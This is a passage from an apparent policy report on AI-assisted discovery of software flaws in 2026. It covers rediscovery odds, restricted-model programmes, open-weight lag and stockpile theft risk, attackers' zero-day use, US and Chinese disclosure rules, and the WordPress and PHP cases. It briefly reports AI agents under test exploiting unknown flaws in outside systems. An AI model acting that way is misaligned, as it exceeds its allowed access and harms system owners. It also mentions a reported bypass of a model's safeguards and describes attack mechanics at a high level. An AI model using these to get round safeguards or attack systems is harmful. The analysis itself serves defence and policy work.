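Teams that search different parts of a program cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team reads only the networking code and the other only the file system, they will find no flaws in common, and the estimated total will be infinite no matter how few flaws the program has.

The published Firefox totals can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left, because Mozilla fixed the flaws from each search before the next model arrived, so GPT-6 Cyber could not find them again. For a fair comparison, two teams, preferably using unrelated models, would need to search the same version and compare their lists before anyone fixed anything.

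### How long a batch of 100 could stay secret

Overlap matters most to someone who wants to build up a secret batch. Suppose an attacker holds 100 zero-days and other people have the same chance of finding each one. If that chance is p a year, the probability that nobody finds any of them within a month is:

(1 − p)^(100/12)

| Chance of rediscovery a year | Chance that none is refound in a month | Average number still secret after a year |
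|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 61% | 94 |
| 19.6% (Herr, Schneier and Morris's highest overall rate, treated as annual) | 16% | 80 |
| 50% (a hypothetical rate with AI) | 0.3% | 50 |

Even at RAND's low rate, an attacker who waits a year has only a 0.3% chance of keeping all 100 flaws secret. An attacker who holds a large batch for long enough will therefore almost certainly lose some of the flaws, but AI could shorten the wait from a year to a month.

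Most of the batch would still be usable after a few flaws were lost, though. At 50% a year, other people would find about six of the 100 in the first month, leaving the attacker with 94. Losing those six might matter a great deal if exploit chains depended on them, or very little if the attacker had substitutes. Faster rediscovery mainly gives an attacker a reason to use the flaws soon after finding them, because waiting would mean losing more of them.

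These odds assume that each flaw is rediscovered independently. But the release of a new model could expose dozens of them in the same week, after months in which nobody found any. If others found either all 100 flaws together or none, the chance of a month without losses would be about 94%, rather than 0.3%, at a rediscovery rate of 50% a year. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. An attacker could therefore keep a large batch intact for longer than the simple calculation implies, but might lose most of it at once.

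A second finder doesn't always end the danger. A researcher will usually report the flaw to the software's maker, but another attacker may keep it secret too, leaving two parties able to use it as a zero-day.

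## Do vendors, defenders and AI companies find the flaws first?

A flaw that two parties find is much less dangerous if one of them can fix it. Software makers, AI companies, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers all now use AI to search for flaws, but their access to code, models and money varies widely.

### What each party has

Software makers, or vendors, are best placed to fix a flaw once it is found, because they have the source code, test systems built for it, and a way to send updates to users. A browser maker that finds a flaw in its own code can sometimes ship the fix before anyone else knows the flaw exists.

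AI companies get the strongest models first. Carlini and colleagues had been using Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws for about a month when Anthropic announced it, and many of the company's partners had been using it for several weeks. But an AI company can't release a fix for somebody else's program, so fixing most of the flaws it finds depends on other people's time.

Outside researchers outnumber vendors' security teams. They look at programs that no vendor is searching and try methods that a single security team might not think of.

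Volunteer maintainers, like the team behind the fictional Tallybook, can release fixes but often have no budget and little spare time. Several hundred Mythos Preview runs on FFmpeg, the video software, cost roughly $10,000. Microsoft could easily pay that, but many volunteer projects couldn't, and their maintainers would still have to check and fix whatever the runs found.

### Who is finding more

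Public records suggest that vendors have gained the most so far. Vendors' own records grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for third parties' records. Lbath and colleagues call this a reversal, because third parties' records had been growing faster since 2022. If these two groups account for all records, the vendors' share rose from about 55% to about 68% in a year.

That share overstates what vendors find themselves, because a vendor also issues records for flaws that outsiders report to it. Mozilla, for example, issued the 41 Firefox records that credit OpenAI.

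Figures from individual companies are more direct. Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have each shipped many times more fixes for their own code than before. For Microsoft, they compared the October 2025 and October 2026 updates. These counts don't show how many flaws are left. Google's CodeMender agent had also contributed 72 security fixes to other people's open-source projects by October 2025. The number of Oracle's records also rose sharply, but the count alone doesn't show how much of the company's searching AI did.

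Newcomers are finding more too. First-time finders received 70% of credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen every year since 2022. The number of credited finders grew faster than the number of records that named a finder, so the average finder had about a fifth fewer records than a year earlier. Credits only go to people whose findings become public, so someone who found a first flaw with AI and sold it to a criminal would not be counted.

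For the same reason, the records can't show who found a given flaw first. A vendor may fix a flaw that an attacker has been using for years.

### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

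The FFmpeg and OpenBSD searches cost about $10,000 to $20,000 each. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 to 10,000 searches. Anthropic gave another $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers respond. Maintainers could also apply for access to the model through a separate programme, and a model can help write fixes as well as find flaws. Even so, the budget paid for far more computing than human labour.

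In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a wider Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and the company blocks fewer of their requests. Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

OpenAI also makes organisations register before using its models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its other programmes focus more on repairs. Patch the Planet sends reports and fixes to open-source maintainers, who have merged 69% of the fixes, according to results published by the security company Trail of Bits. The Defense Factory produces fixes for partners' software, and Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of those had to be undone.

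Governments have also affected who can use these models. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses, but it complied by shutting off both models for all customers. Two weeks later, the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the order on 30 June.

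The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so searches with Mythos Preview may have continued. But defenders learned from the order that they could lose a tool overnight through no fault of their own. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports.

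All eleven Glasswing launch partners are based in the United States, and most are very large. Starting with them is reasonable, since one search of Windows or Chrome can protect hundreds of millions of people. But it means that small suppliers, such as the company that makes the hospital's booking system in the Tallybook example, will be among the last to get access. A foreign vendor's access may also depend on US export policy.

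### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start once attackers can use a comparable model without anyone's permission. The UK's AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare.

For Mythos Preview, that time was about four months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks for safety checks. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". They based this partly on GLM-5.3's exploit rate, which was close to Mythos Preview's.

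Four months is a short time for fixing software. In April, Anthropic's policy allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it. A maintainer who received a report on the day of the announcement could have taken all 135 days and released a fix on 20 August, after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a longer lag for the same model.

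| Estimate | Open-weight models | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | A combined score on cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Models that set open-weight records since 2024 | Twelve security benchmarks | 7.6 months (range 5.4 to 10.0) |

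Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks. It did worse in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so its final result only matched that of a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

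The lag may be smallest in finding flaws, the skill that matters most for building up a batch. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind. Attackers with open-weight models might therefore collect flaws about as fast as the best-equipped defenders but have more trouble exploiting them.

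The estimated lag also depends on the period covered. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Lbath and colleagues fitted a single lag to results going back to 2024, which probably explains why theirs is the longest in the table.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability can overstate or understate their lag in cyber ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag of four months for May 2026, which is shorter than Epoch's later estimate for cyber.

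None of this fully explains why CAISI and Epoch disagree about GLM-5.3. One possible reason is how researchers turn scores into months. They match the open model's score to an earlier closed model's, and closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 in February and a new one scored 60 in April. An open model that scores 60 in August is four months behind. If it scores 58, the last closed model it has matched is February's, so it counts as six months behind. A tiny difference in ability can therefore add two months to the estimate.

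Public benchmarks could understate the gap. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the general lag was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not. According to the analysis, private tests could also overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly.

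Attackers' actual delay could be longer or shorter than the lag measured on any benchmark. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight systems took about 10 months to match the first AI system that could find real flaws without help and was right most of the time. They took about 14 months to match expert accuracy. These are upper limits, because the dates come from published work and an attacker would have no reason to publish. A criminal who gets past a closed model's safeguards, or steals the model, doesn't have to wait for open-weight systems to catch up.

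### The stockpile that defenders build

Companies that search for flaws in order to fix them also end up with long lists of unfixed ones. Over 99% of Mythos Preview's findings were unfixed in April 2026. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports and they had fixed 629 of the flaws, leaving 4,458 unfixed, according to the company's public figures as compiled by Lbath and colleagues. Patch the Planet had another 1,612 reports without a fix.

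Some of these reports may be wrong or describe trivial flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,871 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. However, the totals exclude any flaws Anthropic had found but not yet reported, and all those its partners had found in their own products.

The Chinese company Z.ai used its GLM-5.3 model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were in operating system kernels and browser engines, and 1,097 were of at least medium severity. So US restrictions on models don't determine who holds large numbers of zero-days.

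A thief who copied Anthropic's list would save most of the work of finding the flaws and, for the reviewed reports, of checking them. If only one in 50 of the 4,458 entries were an exploitable flaw in ubiquitous software, the thief would have about 90 such flaws. Many of the reports probably include an input that triggers the flaw, since Anthropic's agents normally produce one, and the thief could use it to start building an exploit. Copies of parts of the list also exist outside the company, because each reviewing firm and each maintainer needs the details of some flaws, although none of them needs the whole list.

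Stealing the model would be worse in the long run than stealing the list of flaws. The thief could keep searching new code, including programs Anthropic had never examined, even after maintainers had fixed every flaw on the list. But both thefts become less valuable as open-weight models improve, because attackers can find more of the same flaws without breaking in.

Anthropic's main answer is that it holds the flaws only until someone fixes them. The company withholds details and has experts check reports first. This lets it control what it reveals and to whom, but does little to protect those details from someone who breaks into its systems.

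The disclosure deadline limits how long a flaw can stay secret after Anthropic reports it, so no deadline applied to the 827 confirmed serious flaws that the company had yet to report in May. Checking every finding carefully makes this backlog grow. Carlini and colleagues expected this and wrote that they might have to relax human review. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,216 reports that no outside firm had reviewed. Sending them reduced the number of flaws that only Anthropic knew about, but not the number without a fix.

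A company could also find flaws only as fast as maintainers can repair them. Anthropic took a step toward this in October with an opt-in search service for open-source projects. Whether slowing down would make people safer depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws.

Suppose that a program has 100 hidden flaws and that attackers will find 10 of them this year on their own. A defender finds all 100 and gets 25 fixed straight away, so attackers find 7.5 of the remaining 75, on average. A 2% chance that someone steals the list of unfixed flaws adds an average of 1.35, for a total of about 9, slightly fewer than the 10 attackers would have found without the defender's search. If the chance of theft is above about 4%, the search leaves attackers with more flaws, on average, than they would have found on their own.

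However, there is a 2% chance that attackers steal the defender's list and get all 75 unfixed flaws on one day. Without the list, they would have about 10 by the end of the year. A defender's search can therefore reduce ordinary attacks while making a sudden, very large batch more likely. The best way to reduce both risks is to fix more of the flaws. If maintainers repaired 75 of the 100, attackers would have about three on average, and a thief could get no more than 25.

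### A sweep before attackers arrive, or a short delay?

Supporters of restricted access argue that who gets a model first matters even if everyone gets it eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but which now mostly help defenders. They expect language models to follow the same course, but warn that attackers could gain a short-term advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. Fasano and colleagues point to the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found before GLM-5.3 appeared.

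The case against restriction is that it came too late or achieved too little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody could keep these abilities from attackers any longer. The evidence was less clear-cut, since AISI still measured a lag of several months in July. Lbath and colleagues conclude more mildly that restriction delays the spread "by months only". They also rate the evidence for access controls as weak, because companies check who their users are but nobody has measured whether this reduces misuse.

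The two sides disagree more about what defenders can do with the delay than about how long it is. Mozilla, with a security team and a browser that updates itself, could fix 271 flaws in one release. A volunteer project that received 50 reports in the same months might have fixed five. Restricting access helps organisations like Mozilla much more, and they are also the most likely to get access.

Open-weight models partly correct that imbalance, because defenders left out of the programmes can use them too. They are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The release that ended the large firms' head start may have given small vendors without an invitation their first chance to search their own code with a model of that quality.

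## What do attackers and governments find and keep?

Criminals and intelligence agencies can download the same open-weight models as small vendors, and they have no reason to report what they find. Outsiders mostly learn about their zero-days when someone detects an attack or an attacker makes a mistake. In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker built with AI.

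### The exploit that Google thinks AI helped build

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent criminal groups that were planning a mass attack together. They had a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone code, after the password.

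An attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was much less powerful than one that lets any stranger run code remotely. But criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and the second check is often all that stops them from using one.

The cause was a logic error in the login code. A developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring the second check. Fuzzers tend to miss logic errors, but a language model can compare the rule with the exception and detect the conflict.

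The exploit was a Python script with long explanatory comments, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a made-up CVSS score. These signs give Google "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that the best models are good at spotting this kind of mistake, but people find such mistakes too.

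Accounts differ on where the flaw was and why the attack failed. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* places the bug in a Python script, but according to Google's report, the script is the exploit and the flaw is in the management tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably hindered the attack, but Google's description of the case mentions no such errors. Google's analysts found the zero-day while examining exploits from the campaign and told the tool's maker. Google says this "may have prevented" the attack.

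The same report covers groups linked to China and North Korea. One group told Gemini that it was a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in router firmware that would allow remote code execution without a login. Others experimented with an add-on for Claude containing more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug bounty platform. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. These examples show how much effort the groups are making, but not how many zero-days they have found.

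AI agents under test have found and used previously unknown flaws in outside systems, so zero-day attacks don't always start with a criminal or a spy.

### How many zero-days attackers use

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It includes a flaw only if someone used it maliciously before a patch was public. The count therefore leaves out zero-days that researchers found first, those that attackers hold but haven't used, and those used only in attacks that nobody has detected.

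Google could not identify the attacker for many of the 90 zero-days. It attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money. For the first time since it began keeping track, Google attributed more to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. A government that can't find zero-days itself can therefore buy access to them.

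The average rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month from January to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Much of that rise came from August, which had 22 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). That leaves an average of about nine for the other seven months. August could be the start of a steeper rise or an unusual month.

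Attacks on n-days grew faster than attacks on zero-days. Attackers used about 18 flaws of all kinds a month in 2026, up from 10.5, and only about three of the extra seven or eight were zero-days. Google's researchers attribute the increase to faster use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study a patch than to search for a new flaw.

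In the third quarter, Google found a criminal system called exploit_agent that compared web applications before and after a patch, wrote an exploit for the patched flaw and ran it without a person directing it, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google learned of the system from a server that its operator had left exposed.

### What the exploitation rate of AI-found flaws measures

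In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examines whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds. Garrity works at VulnCheck, a security company that keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. He combined his own record of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Fourteen of them, or 1.3%, were also on VulnCheck's list.

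| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues, 2025 | Flaws that attackers used before a patch was public | 90 |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Zero-days that attackers used | About 11 a month |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 that Google recorded as exploited | 141, or 0.23% of disclosures |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | Flaws of any age newly added to VulnCheck's list | 495, equal to 1.4% of new CVE records |
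| Garrity, AI-found flaws | Flaws credited to AI that are on the same list | 14 of 1,061, or 1.3% |

VulnCheck's 1.4% is much higher than Google's 0.23% partly because VulnCheck's list draws on more sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 of these sources, including companies that specialise in WordPress plugins, were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. VulnCheck's figure also includes attacks on older flaws.

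VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 116 of the 495 flaws it counted (23.43%) by the day the CVE record appeared. At Google's average rate, there would have been about 66 zero-days in six months. The two counts use slightly different definitions. If a maker releases a patch before the CVE record appears, a flaw first attacked between those dates would meet VulnCheck's test but not Google's.

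Garrity notes that 1.3% is close to the usual rate. But the usual rate is the number of attacks on flaws of any age divided by the number of new records. The AI-found flaws are probably mostly recent, and attackers have had less time to exploit them, so their rate could be above average for flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, chance could also have produced 1.3% from a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

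Attackers have reason to want these flaws. Google found that half of the flaws it judged were probably found by AI led to remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. It attributes much of the difference to researchers aiming AI agents at important systems. That could explain why Lbath and colleagues, who compared records from the same issuers, found no such difference in severity.

Garrity concludes that the risk is real but that companies have exaggerated it. His evidence reasonably supports that conclusion for published flaws. Attackers had used only one of the flaws in the 126 CVE records he traced to Anthropic's large scan.

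But the count of 1,061 includes only flaws that somebody found, reported and published. Attackers who use them are often following defenders' work. For example, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers began using it only after its disclosure. A flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret appears in neither the 14 nor the 1,061, so the 1.3% rate does not measure how many such flaws attackers hold.

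### What a hidden stockpile would reveal

Counts of zero-day attacks are closer to the question, but they too depend on what attackers do with their flaws:

detected zero-days = number held × share used × share of those that someone detects

Suppose one set of attackers holds 20 zero-days, uses half of them in a year and gets caught using half of those. Another set holds 1,000, uses 2% and gets caught using a quarter of those. Defenders detect five zero-days in each case.

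If criminals held very large numbers of zero-days, they would probably use a bigger share of them. They would have reason to hurry because others would find the same flaws sooner, and a criminal makes no money from an unused exploit. We would expect more zero-day attacks, with more of them by less skilled groups on less valuable targets. Exploit prices should also fall as supply grows. Attack counts have not jumped in this way, apart from August 2026. Google attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023.

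Defenders would also discover more often that somebody had already used a flaw they were fixing. The share of flaws on VulnCheck's list that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. The share can fall just because attacks on n-days are rising, but the number of flaws used by publication day doesn't seem to have grown either. VulnCheck added about 450 flaws to its list in the second half of 2025. If the share for the whole year applied to those months, attackers had used about 130 of them by publication day, compared with 116 in the next six months.

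This is moderate evidence that criminals did not have a huge stockpile of zero-day flaws in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the months since August, when the open-weight model GLM-5.3 appeared, and very weak evidence about intelligence agencies. An agency may use a flaw against a few people and then not use it again for a year, because every use risks exposing it.

Some attacks are also hard to detect. Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was higher. They offer two explanations for the fall in detected browser attacks: browsers have become harder to break into, and attackers have become better at hiding.

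Even a large campaign can go unnoticed for weeks. Criminals were using at least one zero-day to break into Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, and possibly from July. Google started tracking the campaign in late September, when the criminals emailed executives at many organisations to say they had stolen data, which a spy would not have done.

AI's part in an attack is even easier to hide. Google can see what people ask Gemini, but not what a group asks an open-weight model running on the group's own computers. The attackers could have removed much of Google's evidence of AI use by deleting the odd comments and the invented score from the Python script. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that for every zero-day it can trace to AI "there are probably many more". This is an expert's judgement that nobody has the data to check.

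Attackers may also be stealing source code. A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 targeted technology companies' intellectual property, which may have included source code, and Charrier and colleagues warn that the thieves could use such code to find new zero-days. AI agents would make stolen code more valuable because they could search all of it quickly.

### Keep or disclose: the US process

Governments that hack for intelligence or war have a reason to keep some flaws secret, even though those flaws endanger their own citizens. In the United States, agencies weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds or obtains a publicly unknown flaw submits it for review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts much of the country's electronic spying, runs the VEP's secretariat and passes the flaw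 to the other agencies.

An Equities Review Board then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. They consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and also consider the damage to companies and allies if the secret came out. The board tries to reach agreement and votes if it can't. Once a year, it reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

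Agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can prevent disclosure, for example if an agency buys an exploit on condition of secrecy. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but its published figures don't include the number it kept.

Hackers sometimes want to disclose the flaws they find. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) says the NSA itself wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. Healey and Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argue that AI will find so many flaws that the process for deciding which to disclose must change.

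### China's 48-hour rule

China's main rule covers flaws that companies know about, whereas the VEP covers flaws that the US government knows about. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The ministry shares the reports with other authorities. The rule encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the government but does not require it. It forbids them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

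Few makers can fix a serious flaw and get the fix to every user within 48 hours, so the Chinese government will often know of a flaw while it is still a zero-day. Officials could use that time to protect Chinese networks, attack foreign ones or both. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese zero-day attacks. Google's later counts show no clear trend, with 12 zero-days attributed to Chinese espionage groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025.

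As AI finds more flaws, companies will file more early reports under the rule. A foreign company that sells its products in China may have to pass a report from Anthropic or OpenAI to the ministry before a fix exists. A volunteer project with no business in China would not have this duty. A government could therefore obtain part of the defenders' stockpile through companies' legal compliance, without theft.

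### What the United States changed in 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in consultation with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse coordinates searches so that participants don't duplicate each other's work, and companies join voluntarily.

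The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in July with open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure. It helps participants decide what to fix first but doesn't order companies to fix anything, as SC Media notes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, had criticised the order for not explaining how flaws found by AI would reach defenders, though it did explain how the government would measure AI's ability to find them.

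The order also asks AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to assess how such models could serve both defence and attack. During that month, an agency could learn what kinds of flaws a new model can find, before the companies that have to fix those flaws can use it.

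Gold Eagle and the early reviews give the government more information about unfixed flaws, which makes the rules on keeping those flaws more important. Healey and Daniel were still calling for changes to the rules in September.

### Is a flaw still worth keeping?

When AI makes flaws easier to find, a government agency has less reason to keep one secret. Rivals are more likely to find and use the same flaw, and the agency loses less by giving it up because it can look for another. An agency that once spent a year finding a way into a particular router might now find another in weeks. The exception is a flaw that only the agency's own model can find, but other models may be able to find it within a few months.

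Yearly reviews would also become too slow. At RAND's estimated rate of rediscovery, a kept flaw has about a 6% chance of being found by someone else before its next review. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, the board would have to review each flaw about once a month to keep the chance that low. The board would also have more new cases, since an agency that found 2,000 flaws a year would send it about eight every working day, each needing comments from several departments.

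However, if flaws are plentiful, as Schneier believed in 2014, disclosing one barely hinders a rival, so an agency that considers flaws one at a time could justify keeping each of them. This argument is weaker for a whole stockpile, because a thief or a leak could release all of it at once.

Disclosure also protects people only if somebody fixes the flaw. In November 2026, maintainers already had thousands of flaws reported by AI companies that they hadn't fixed. If the NSA reported another 2,000, many would stay unfixed for months, and more people would know about them.

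## What happened when AI found critical flaws in WordPress, PHP and Java in 2026?

Researchers using OpenAI's models found critical flaws in three pieces of widely used software in 2026: WordPress in July, PHP in August and Java in the autumn. All three flaws had a fix within about ten weeks, unlike thousands of others that were reported. Each could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in, but attackers found some much harder to exploit than others.

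### WordPress: mass attacks within two days

About a third of the world's websites run on WordPress. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search WordPress core, the code that every WordPress site shares. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that finding a working attack took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing. The company says the attack was the first of its kind in WordPress core in almost a decade. Kues still had to choose where to look, steer the model and check what it produced.

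The attack, wp2shell, chained two flaws. One was an SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a command to the site's database. Defences such as memory randomisation don't protect against this. According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, the chain worked on default installations of any version released since December 2025. Sites that hadn't been updated for a year were therefore not vulnerable to this attack, though they probably were to older ones. Searchlight's figure of "hundreds of millions of websites" may count all WordPress sites, not just those on a recent version.

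On 15 July, Searchlight told its customers how to protect themselves. WordPress released the fix two days later, on a Friday, and many sites installed it automatically. Searchlight held back the technical details so that other site owners could update over the weekend, but people worked out the attack from the patch, and exploits were circulating within hours. By 19 July there were reports of mass attacks.

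Cloudflare wrote two firewall rules to block the malicious requests before they reached a site, and applied them automatically for customers on free plans. But Searchlight says millions of sites were still vulnerable after the fix came out. Wiz saw attackers install web shells, hidden programs that let an intruder return even after the owner has updated WordPress.

Searchlight doesn't say how many sites were hacked, so the damage is hard to compare with the other two cases. It may have been the worst of the three, because the same exploit would work across default installations.

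Searchlight reports no attacks on wp2shell before the fix. But a few months earlier, its researchers had used AI to help find several flaws in cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage websites, and attackers had already been exploiting one of those flaws two months before the researchers found it.

### PHP: a problem people had already noticed

The first PHP flaw was partly known before AI found it. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, which draws on the PHP project's own account, traces it to 2024, when a developer fixing problems from an outside audit noticed signs of trouble in how PHP behaved when it ran out of memory. Nobody had shown how to attack it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to extensions. The developers couldn't agree, and the work stalled.

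On 11 August 2026, twelve days into a new audit, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that the same underlying mistake allowed remote code execution. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. The maintainers made the repair their top priority. AI may therefore have helped mainly by showing that a known problem was dangerous, which ended two years of delay.

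The project has called that delay an organisational failure, but it also had few people to do the work. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu*. From July, the maintainers also published 15 CVE records and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

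Both flaws, known as PHP2Shell, depend on a request failing at the wrong moment. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request's data, and the clean-up code then treats the half-finished data as complete. In the second, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and a later request uses it. To take control of a server, an attacker must know its memory layout, which varies between versions and builds of PHP. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) rates the risk highest when PHP runs inside the Apache web server, because an attack can then succeed before any of the site's own code runs.

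About 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws go back to a version from 2012, but counts of the machines at risk vary widely. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that the scanning service Censys counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October. VirusTotal, which Google owns, counted just over five million internet addresses running PHP, vulnerable or not, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. One address can host many installations, which could explain much of the difference. Scans can also count patched machines as vulnerable, because some suppliers add a fix to an old version of PHP without changing its version number.

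### How the secret got out

MeriTalk reports that OpenAI spent two months helping the maintainers, security companies and government agencies prepare for the announcement. Linux distributors received the patches in advance so that their users could update at once. Everyone was supposed to keep the information secret until 14:00 UTC on 22 October, but it began to leak two days earlier.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
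|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward by a day |
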